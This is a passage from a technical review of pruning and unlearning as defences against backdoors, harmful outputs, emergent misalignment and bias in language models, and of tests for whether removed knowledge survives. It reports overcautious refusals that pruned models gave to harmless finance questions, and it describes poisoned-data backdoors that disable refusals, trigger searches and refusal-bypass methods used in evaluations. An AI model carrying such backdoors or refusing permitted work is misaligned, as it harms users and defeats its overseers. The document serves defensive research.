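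The result also depends on how many steps the method takes to search for the worst changes. With the limit at 0.4, one step left an attack success rate of 0.46% on one backdoor, while ten steps left 31.34%. When the search is too strong, so many neurons look suspicious that the method can no longer pick out the right ones. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success to choose the best setting. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known backdoor instead, and report that settings chosen this way also worked on others.

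Later comparisons show that the success of pruning also depends on the kind of backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found that ANP did relatively well whether the attacker had tampered with a small or a larger share of the training data, except on a few attacks. More tampering can make a backdoor easier to find because it has a stronger effect on the network. On one attack, ANP deleted 328 neurons when 5% of the training images carried the trigger and 466 when 10% did. According to the paper, activation patterns can also change a lot with the trigger and the amount of tampering, which makes pruning defences inconsistent.

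### Backdoors in language models

Dormant neurons can hold backdoors in language models too. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes Lazarus, a Microsoft researcher's demonstration that a handful of dormant neurons is enough to hold one.

Backdoors from training on tampered data may be more spread out. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary pruning would remove such backdoors before it removed general ability. They expected it might, because pre-training builds general skills from varied data and stores them redundantly, while a backdoor comes from a narrow round of fine-tuning. They pruned backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters in five ways, including removing attention heads, MLP layers and the smallest weights. None of the methods used knowledge of the trigger.

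Some of the backdoors stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and others made its answers strongly negative in tone. The table gives approximate averages.

| Pruning | Refusal backdoor works | Tone backdoor works | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 46% | 58% |
| Half of attention heads or MLP layers | 7–10% | 26% | 43–45% |
| 90% removed | – | 61–81% | 24% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal backdoors are more localised than general ability and that tone backdoors are not. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks. The models kept about three quarters of their original MMLU score, but guessing would give 25%. They lost about 40% of their score above that level, while the refusal backdoor lost between a half and two thirds of its success. The backdoor's average starting success rate of 21% also includes many models in which it hardly worked.

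Removing half the heads or layers cut the tone backdoor's success by about 43%, roughly as much as it cut general ability. The rise in the backdoor's success at 90% removal is harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues think the backdoor persists or grows stronger while everything else fails, but a badly damaged model might also produce text that a judge marks as negative for other reasons. Either way, heavy pruning did not make these models safe to use.

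The best pruning rule may also depend on the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of removing the least informative attention heads while monitoring accuracy on clean data. A gradient-based score worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, while methods based on reinforcement learning or uncertainty estimates worked better when it was a writing style. A defender would therefore need to know the type of trigger to choose among these methods.

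Another approach is to look for the trigger before deleting anything. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) searches for short strings that make a model respond to harmful requests as if they were harmless. It then compares each MLP neuron's average activation with and without such a string. A neuron counts as critical if its average activation rises enough in both absolute and relative terms, or changes sign. The method multiplies the weights of critical neurons by a factor below 1, and a factor of zero deletes the neurons.

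The requirement about proportion favours quiet neurons, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 is an increase of 500%, whereas a rise from 5 to 5.5 is an increase of 10%. The selected neurons all respond to the trigger, but they do not have to be dormant in normal use, and one that changes sign may have been strongly active.

Li and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They report that changing about 0.1% of neurons reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks by more than 95%, so a backdoor that had worked 60% of the time would work less than 3% of the time. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary tests.

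Gradient-based searches may not find a backdoor's real trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried three on their backdoored models, and none recovered it. The searches found strings that got around refusals in general, without using the backdoor. Testing about 24,000 candidate strings one by one worked better and ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had included it among the candidates.

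Li and colleagues' method could work from an approximate trigger. They found that altered and shortened versions of a trigger could still set off the backdoor, although success ranged from 6% to 70% depending on the version and the model. The method would have more trouble with a backdoor that responds only to one exact phrase, or to a topic rather than a string.

Li and colleagues also compared how a model processes different kinds of prompt. In the early layers, a harmful request with the trigger looked much like the same request without it, but by the last layers it looked more like a harmless request. The trigger apparently interferes with the process the model constantly uses to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

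*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found a similar overlap. A backdoor can correspond to a single direction in a model's activations, but this direction is correlated with the ones that control refusal, so deleting it outright made the models less safe. The paper's method, NEEDLE, edits the weights layer by layer to remove the backdoor direction while preserving the part that refusal depends on. Across two model families and six attacks, it left the lowest attack success rates of the defences compared, with little loss of ability or safety. It needs information about the trigger, so the defender has to know something about the behaviour to remove and what to keep.

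## Targeted pruning: removing a named behaviour

Ordinary pruning scores components on one set of data. Targeted pruning scores them on two sets, one with examples of the unwanted behaviour and one with examples of what the model should still be able to do. It then deletes the components that matter for the unwanted behaviour but not much for anything else.

### Selective pruning of neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced an early version for language models, which they called selective pruning. For each neuron $n$, they measured the average size of its activation $z_n$ on a dataset $D$:

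$$I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|$$

They did this for a "forget" dataset and a "retain" dataset, then took the ratio:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the aim is to remove programming ability. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on ordinary prose scores about 6, while a second neuron with averages of 3.0 and 2.5 scores about 1.2. The method deletes the first neuron before the second. The second neuron is five times as active on code, but deleting it would also disturb the model's performance on prose.

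Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each round, because backup components can take over when others are removed. In the largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, next-token accuracy had fallen by about 35% on code when it had fallen by 5% on general text. By the time accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, because Python has more in common with them than code has with general text.

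The method also reduced toxic writing. For GPT-2 Large, the share of generated comments that were toxic fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. For Llama 2 7B, the share fell from 1.5% to zero, and the MMLU score fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make networks more redundant, and so make their abilities harder to separate. The table shows the largest gap they found between the fall in accuracy on code and the fall on general text. A larger gap means better separation.

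| | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | RoBERTa-355M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate in training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| Gap after pruning MLP neurons | 59.6 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Gap after pruning attention neurons | 28.4 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 46.6 |

For MLP neurons, separation was worst in Pythia, the only model trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, but the evidence is weak because the models also differ in their training data and design. Neurons can be both specialised and redundant. If four neurons share a programming function and all have low activations on prose, all four get a high ratio and the method deletes them together.

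The method needs a dataset that captures the behaviour, but Pochinkov and Schoots note that people will often want to remove abilities they have no dataset for. A behaviour that nobody has seen is one example. Pochinkov and Schoots also leave open whether the pruned models lost their knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code, and they did not test how quickly the models could relearn what they had lost.

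Another weakness is that the score measures how active a neuron is but not what its activity does. A neuron that is active on toxic text might help produce that text or suppress it, and it would get a high ratio in both cases.

### Keeping the sign

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, wanted to make a model unable to give harmful answers even when someone gets around its refusals. Their method, B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), deletes individual weights instead of neurons. It uses a score that distinguishes weights that support a behaviour from weights that oppose it.

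They started with 412 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful response from a version of the same model whose refusals they had disabled. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response. Each weight's score is its value times its gradient, averaged over the examples:

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

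This is SNIP's first-order score with the sign kept, so deleting the weight changes the loss by about $-I_{ij}$. A weight with a negative score supports the behaviour, because deleting it makes the harmful response less likely, while a weight with a positive score works against it.

They then scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time using the absolute value, to protect any weight with a large effect in either direction. The weights to delete are

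$$S(p, q) = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

Here $S_{\text{harmful}}(q)$ is the fraction $q$ of weights with the most negative scores on harmful responses, and $S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$ is the fraction $p$ with the largest absolute scores on ordinary responses. The backslash means "in the first set but not the second".

Suppose a network has four weights, and the method takes the two most negative scores as candidates and protects the one weight that matters most for ordinary answers:

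| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful responses | Signed score | Absolute score on ordinary answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.02 | Deleted |
| B | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.36 | 0.30 | Candidate, but protected |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.42 | 0.03 | Kept |
| D | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.01 | Kept |

A and B are the candidates, and B is also the protected weight, so the method deletes only A. The loss on harmful responses rises by about 0.40, which multiplies the probability of a typical harmful response by $e^{-0.40} \approx 0.67$. Ranking by absolute score would have put C first, and deleting C would lower the loss by about 0.42 and make the harmful response about 1.5 times as likely. Orgad and colleagues confirmed that deleting weights whose scores had the opposite sign made models more harmful.

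They chose $p$ and $q$ separately for each model, using a validation set of harmful requests and a test of factual knowledge. For their Llama model, the candidates were 0.004% of the weights and the protected set was 0.07%. They deleted about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's parameters, or at most about 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. This implies that most of the Llama candidates were also important for ordinary answers and so were kept.

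### How far harmful responses fell

Orgad and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a harmless answer) to 1 (specific and useful help with a harmful request). The tests used several methods of getting around refusals, and the hardest test combined two strong methods.

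The table gives results for the hardest test. Results in the first two numeric columns come from validation requests in the same dataset as the scoring examples, and those in the last column come from a separate dataset.

| Model | Harmfulness before pruning | Largest fall that cost at most 10 points of factual accuracy | Harmfulness left on the separate dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 97.0% | 0.35 |
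| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 96.6% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.66 | 91.8% | 0.46 |

The method worked less well on the separate dataset. The unpruned Llama model scored 0.67 there, so pruning removed only about half of its harmfulness. Part of the gap may come from the pruning settings, because the validation figures are the best results from a range of settings, while the last column uses one chosen setting for each model. Still, a model that scores 0.35 or 0.46 gives a lot of harmful help.

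Across five other types of attack, pruning lowered harmfulness by 32% to more than 99%, depending on the attack and the model. The smallest drop was in Qwen2.5 32B after further training on harmless data, which can weaken a model's refusals by itself. Its harmfulness score was 0.22 without pruning and 0.15 with it.

A pruned model usually went back to refusing when its refusals were intact. When they were disabled, it often responded to harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text. Its answers to trivia questions stayed as coherent as before, so the deletion had not made its writing incoherent in general. Pruning did lower accuracy on factual questions, from 68% to 64% in the Llama model and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5 14B, and average accuracy on several reasoning tests fell by four or five points. The largest losses were in following instructions.

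### Testing whether the choice of weights matters

As a control, Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, taking the same number from each matrix and matching the sizes of the weights deleted earlier. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, which suggests that the earlier reduction in harmfulness depended on which weights were deleted, not just how many.

They also kept the top-ranked weights and deleted a similar number of the next-ranked ones. This reduced harmfulness less than deleting the top-ranked weights did, and the difference was larger in harder tests. In the Llama model, it also did more damage to instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative, but the weights' importance to harmful responses declines gradually down the list, with no clear cutoff.

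The weights are also spread through the network. Orgad and colleagues looked for a block of consecutive layers where deleting the chosen weights would work as well as deleting them everywhere. For refusals, five to seven layers were enough. For harmful responses, the block had to cover half the layers in the Llama model, and even half was not enough in the Qwen models. Deleting whole layers would therefore be a poor way to remove harmful responses.

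### Transfer between types of harm

Orgad and colleagues then scored weights on one type of harm and tested the pruned model on another. For example, when they scored on malware and tested on privacy violations, they left out any scoring request that involved both. Deleting the weights found using one type of harm greatly reduced most other types, even those with no obvious connection to it.

The researchers also measured how much the sets of weights overlapped. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was substantial between two types of harm and close to zero between a type of harm and factual questions.

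Earlier versions of the paper, titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, described the mechanism as unified. The current version claims only that different types of harm share some components, which fits the evidence better because the sets of components overlap but are not identical.

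Ponkshe and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited by Orgad and colleagues, looked for directions in weight space that would cleanly separate safety training from everything else and did not find them. Their result and the pruning result can both hold, because the pruning result concerns small sets of individual weights rather than broad directions across many weights.

### Refusing harmless requests

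Pruning also made the models more cautious about harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ordinary questions about personal finance, a subject close to some requests that models learn to refuse. The Llama model refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of the questions, but they now often apologised first, which neither had done before pruning. The 14-billion-parameter version did so in 73.0% of cases and the 32-billion-parameter version in 45.9%.

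General benchmarks mostly missed this problem. A company that pruned the Llama model and tested it only on mathematics, coding and factual knowledge could release a financial assistant that refused to help most of its users.

After pruning, the models could still recognise and explain harm, which would be useful for moderating content, but they often refused to do so. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, the Llama model refused half the time before pruning and every time afterwards. Qwen2.5 14B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 99%.

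Orgad and colleagues got around these refusals to see what ability was left. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of the explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in the Llama model and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen2.5 14B. The Llama model also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, compared with 2% before. Harmful responses fell much further than either ability, which is good support for the paper's distinction between producing harm and understanding it. However, the separation is incomplete, and the refusals make the remaining understanding hard to use.

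### Why some abilities do not come apart

The same method failed to isolate factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues used it to delete the weights that mattered most for answering 1,000 trivia questions, factual accuracy and the ability to produce harmful responses fell roughly in proportion. Recalling facts probably depends on weights that many other abilities also use. The B-TAP results therefore do not show that every behaviour with a name and a dataset has its own set of removable weights.

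Even for harmful responses, the separation was weak in models without alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and prefer acceptable answers. The table shows the largest fall in harmfulness achieved with a loss of at most 10 points of factual accuracy. The easier test partly bypassed refusals, and the harder one also disabled them.

| Model | Easier test | Harder test |
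|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, early pre-training | 47.1% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, after training on example responses | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no explicit safety training | 90.4% | 39.7% |

The OLMo models come from successive stages of one training process. In the model trained on example responses, pruning appeared to work well in the easier test, but mostly because it made the model refuse more often. When the researchers disabled refusals, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 38.5%. The next stage was preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. After that stage, pruning worked even with refusals disabled.

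Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training gathers the weights critical for harmful responses into a small set that is easier to separate. They note that they would need a controlled experiment to tell whether this effect comes from alignment training specifically or from additional training in general. Model size also matters, since they could not separate harmful responses from general ability in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

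If their explanation is right, targeted pruning works best on behaviour that developers have already trained against. It would be less useful for behaviour that developers noticed only after training, because training would not have separated the weights behind it from the rest. The experiments did not test such a case.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

Deleting the chosen weights greatly reduces harmful responses, so the model normally needs these weights to produce them. Orgad and colleagues describe this as evidence that the weights are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. If all the other weights were set to zero, the model would stop working, because a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and reasoning.

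The claim that the deleted weights were necessary also needs some qualification, because the pruned models still sometimes gave harmful answers in the hardest test. Other weights may have served the same function all along, or taken it over after the pruning.

Orgad and colleagues largely restored the pruned models' harmful responses by fine-tuning them on just 30 harmful examples. Thirty examples could hardly have retaught the models all the relevant facts, so most of the knowledge must have survived pruning. Recovery was incomplete, however. A second model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median was 9 for models that had been fine-tuned but never pruned. The pruned models scored lower, and their answers often had the format of a harmful response but no usable content.

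### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice might suggest theft or fraud when someone asks an unrelated question. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning a model before such fine-tuning could stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

They used three sets of bad examples: medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, and risky financial advice. Each set had 6,000 examples, and the procedure was the same for all three:

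1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on 5,000 of the examples.
2. Have this copy answer the other 1,000 prompts.
3. Use those answers to score the weights, and delete the chosen weights from the original model, which has not had the bad fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

They then gave each model eight open-ended questions in two formats. A response counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. Bad financial advice from a model trained on bad financial advice did not count, because it would show only that the model had learned its training examples.

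Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and for all three subjects. In most cases, deleting weights found using one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another. Deleting random weights did not help, and deleting the weights for harmful responses helped only occasionally and by less. The models therefore seem to use largely different weights when they comply with a harmful request and when they misbehave without one.

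Pruning could have worked by making the model worse at learning from the bad examples. To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues tested the models on the 1,000 prompts they had used for scoring. The pruned models had learned the narrow behaviour as well as the unpruned ones. A pruned model fine-tuned on bad medical advice would still give bad medical advice, but be less likely to misbehave on other subjects.

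General ability mostly survived, although Qwen2.5 14B lost a significant amount of coding ability when the scoring used extreme sports. Pruning came before the bad fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that pruning could repair a model that is already broadly misaligned. Finding the weights to prune also required a bad fine-tuning run first, though the transfer between subjects suggests that it need not be exactly the one people are worried about.

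### Racial bias in new contexts

When researchers pruned a model to reduce racial bias in one context, the pruning worked less well in others. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice that would include a number. In the main test, the user asked how much to offer a seller first for something such as a car or a piano. The prompts differed only in the seller's name, which people tend to associate with either Black or white Americans.

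They measured bias as the difference between the average answers for the two groups of names, divided by the standard deviation. The unpruned model scored −0.59, meaning that it suggested lower offers to sellers with Black-associated names. This score was an average over the ten products with the largest differences, which the researchers had picked from a set of 30.

Their method also uses a set difference, but between two groups of prompts instead of between harmful and ordinary data. They scored each neuron by its activation times its weights, much as Wanda does. They listed the top 40% of neurons for prompts with Black-associated names, removed from the list any neuron in the top 35% for white-associated names, and deleted the neurons still on the list from the network. They scored attention heads differently, based on how strongly later words attended to the name.

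The table shows the bias left in the purchase questions after deleting components found in different places. Zero means no average difference.

| Where the researchers found the components | Bias after deleting neurons | Bias after deleting attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Questions about services, activities and personal finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

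Pruning neurons identified using questions about the same product almost eliminated the bias. Pruning neurons identified using other kinds of question removed only 37% of it, and pruning attention heads identified that way removed almost none. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context, with no single "bias neuron". They argue that legal responsibility should therefore fall partly on the companies that deploy a model for a particular use, since they are better placed to find the bias that matters there.

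The way they chose which neurons to delete may exaggerate how poorly pruning generalises. For the same product, they deleted every neuron on that product's list. For the nine other products, they deleted only neurons that appeared on all nine lists, and for the other kinds of question, only those on all nine lists from those questions. A neuron that contributed to bias in eight of the nine would stay. The more general versions therefore deleted fewer neurons, which could explain some of the weaker effect.

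The overlap between lists is also hard to interpret. Between 12% and 16% of the neurons on a list from another kind of question were also on a purchase list, which Ma and colleagues treat as small. Chance would produce an overlap equal to the purchase list's share of all neurons. Each list is the top 40% of neurons minus at most 35% of all neurons, so that share is at least 5%. The observed overlap could be up to about three times what chance would produce, or close to chance if the lists were longer than this minimum.

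The test of remaining ability was narrow. At least 98% of the pruned models' answers were numbers within the range of the original model's answers, but this does not show whether the models could still write, reason or answer factual questions. Ma and colleagues did not protect neurons that were important for ordinary text, whereas Orgad and colleagues did protect such weights.

The models' earlier training may explain why pruning transfers better for harmful responses than for racial bias. Developers teach models to refuse many types of harmful request in similar ways, which could bring together the weights behind those responses. They are less likely to train a model specifically to suggest the same price for a piano whoever is selling it. The difference could also come from the methods. Orgad and colleagues deleted individual weights, which they chose using signed gradients and only one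 type of harm. Ma and colleagues used activations to choose whole neurons, and deleted only those that appeared on nine lists. Applying one method to both behaviours in the same model would help separate these explanations.

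## Whether a pruned ability is gone or only blocked

After targeted pruning, a model may stop giving harmful answers because it has lost the knowledge behind them, or because it can no longer express knowledge it still has. Orgad and colleagues restored most of their pruned models' harmful responses with 30 examples, which suggests the models still had the knowledge. Most research on this question studies unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities. Unlearning methods usually fine-tune the model instead of deleting parts of it, but the same tests work on pruned models.

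### Three claims and the tests for them

A developer who says that a model has lost an ability could be making any of three claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour no longer appears | Ordinary prompts or a standard benchmark | How the model acts when nobody is trying to get around the change |
| Nobody can elicit the behaviour | Jailbreaks, reworded questions, changes to activations, further training | One success disproves the claim, while failures cover only the methods tried |
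| The information is no longer in the weights | Retraining on some of the removed facts, then testing on others | Recovery disproves the claim, while a lack of recovery only supports it |

Developers have often relied on the first two. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced questions that measure hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. The Center reported, as signs of success, that the model's score on the questions fell to the level of guessing and that jailbreaks no longer extracted the knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, criticises methods that change a model's weights for resting on the assumption that its answers to a set of questions are enough to show what it still knows.

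Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the third claim exactly. Take a question that is practically impossible to answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. If history had gone the other way, $Y$ would be different, and so would the trained weights. Unlearning has fully removed the information if the final weights would show no trace of that difference:

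$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the answer from the weights. If the two years are equally likely beforehand and a procedure can identify the correct one from the weights 90% of the time, the mutual information is at least 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

Under this definition, even a score of zero can indicate that the information remains. If a model always chose the wrong year, anyone who noticed the pattern could find the right answer by reversing its choice.

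### Retraining after concept neurons are gone

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether a concept returns after pruning. They used three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, and fine-tuned them for three epochs to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then tried to remove the concept of place names. They ranked each neuron $n$ by the difference between its average activation on place names and on other words:

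$$r_n = \left|\,\bar z_n(\text{places}) - \bar z_n(\text{other words})\,\right|$$

They deleted the top half of the neurons in the model and retrained the rest on the same labelled text. The table shows the F1 score for all types of name. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The last row is a control, in which they deleted the same number of neurons at random.

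| Model and neurons deleted | Before pruning | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly all its performance in two epochs of retraining. In one run, deleting the neurons for place names lowered its score on place names alone from 0.959 to 0.049, and after the two epochs the score was back to 0.941. Lo and colleagues got similar results when they deleted the neurons for people's names.

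The recovery shows that the pruned model could relearn the concept. It is weaker evidence that the concept had survived pruning, because the retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names. The original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so two epochs of retraining may have been enough to teach much of the task from scratch.

The DistilGPT2 results also cast doubt on how well the ranking found the right neurons. Deleting the supposed place neurons did much less damage than deleting neurons at random. Lo and colleagues describe recovery after random pruning as slower, but the randomly pruned model gained 0.111 in its first two epochs, compared with 0.069 for the model that lost its supposed place neurons. The randomly pruned model scored lower after those two epochs because it had started lower.

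### Where the concept returned

Lo and colleagues ranked the surviving neurons again after retraining to see where the concept went. In DistilBERT, the last layer had held the largest share of the neurons that responded most to place names, at 22%. After retraining, it held 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from the last layer to the one before it. In GPT-2, the neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

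These figures show where the concept is strongest, but not how strong it is. Lo and colleagues define a neuron's saliency as its position in the ranking, so half the neurons would count as salient even in a model with hardly any trace of the concept. The recovered F1 scores are better evidence that the model could use the concept again.

Neurons that took up the concept often seem to have responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian", along with "Bronze" and "Egyptian" from the original list. Lo and colleagues conclude that such neurons become polysemantic, representing both the pruned concept and their old one.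 They warn that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a tendency.

If they are right, pruning the concept a second time would do more damage to the rest of the model.

Later evidence suggests that lists of top words can make neurons look more mixed than they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is part of the answer (John the Ripper and the apostle John). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

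Lo and colleagues studied individual neurons through the words that activated them, so their evidence does not show whether the retrained neurons had two separate effects on the output. The two studies also used models of very different sizes, and Shone and Dunlap did not study neurons that had relearned a pruned concept.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids the main problem with relearning experiments, which is that the retraining may teach the model the very thing it had lost. They start with a set of facts that are independent, meaning that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others. The test has four steps:

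1. Apply unlearning to all the facts.
2. Split the facts at random into a retraining set $T$ and a test set $V$.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
4. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

Suppose $T$ includes the year of one historical event and $V$ the year of another. Fine-tuning on the first year does not teach the model the second. If the model now gets the second right, the answer must already have been in its weights before fine-tuning, which only got the model to use it.

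Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. One dataset covered the years of major 20th-century events, another used MMLU questions from widely separated subjects, and a third was a version of WMDP without the questions that relied on the same information. They ran the unlearning on plain text and retrained on multiple-choice questions so that the result would not depend on a single format.

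They tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the facts it should forget while keeping its performance on other text:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the text the model should keep. The second method, RMU, disturbs the activations in some layers when the model is given hazardous text. The third trains the model on false statements made from the wrong answers to each question.

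They measured success by the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on } V \text{ after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy of the original model on } V \text{ after retraining on } T}$$

For facts learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Giving the original model the same retraining matters because practice with the question format could raise any model's score.

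The recovery rate includes points earned by guessing, so it does not mean that 88% of the information survived. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 70.4%, a recovery rate of 88%. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, for a rate of 31%. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model has recovered about 83% of the original model's advantage.

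On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%. Retraining still brought back much of the accuracy on the forgotten facts, so the stronger unlearning had damaged knowledge it was meant to protect without fully removing its target.

### When the information did seem to disappear

A fourth dataset, made up of random birth years for invented people, gave a different result. Deeb and Roger had to teach the model these birth years by fine-tuning before they could remove them. RMU again left a high recovery rate, but the other two methods left rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same kind of retraining, so a rate below 35% is close to what guessing would produce.

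Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, unwanted behaviour that enters a model late, such as a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, could be easier to remove. But they tested only one dataset learned through fine-tuning, a list of birthdays, which is very different from a backdoor. The result also means that researchers who test unlearning on invented facts may overestimate how well it works on real ones.

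The test can also miss information that is still in the network. If a method blocked each fact in a different part of the network, unblocking the facts in $T$ might not unblock those in $V$, and the score after retraining would stay low. To check for this, Deeb and Roger hid facts in a model themselves. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, but it might miss facts hidden in other ways.

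The test requires facts that can be learned independently of one another. Deeb and Roger note that it does not suit a skill such as programming, because practice on one programming task helps with others. A tendency such as flattery would present the same problem.

### Right answers behind low scores

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (23 November 2026) examined what unlearning does inside a model. They did the research in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Infobae reports that they tested 23 publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in WMDP's cybersecurity section.

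In the standard test, the model chooses A, B, C or D. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was the most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

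This test involves no retraining and gives the models no new information about cybersecurity. A model with no relevant knowledge should rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, unless the wording gives it away. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that the information is gone from those 14 models. It doesn't establish whether the other nine lost the information, because a different test might reveal it.

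Shone and Dunlap found two ways in which unlearning had concealed the answers.

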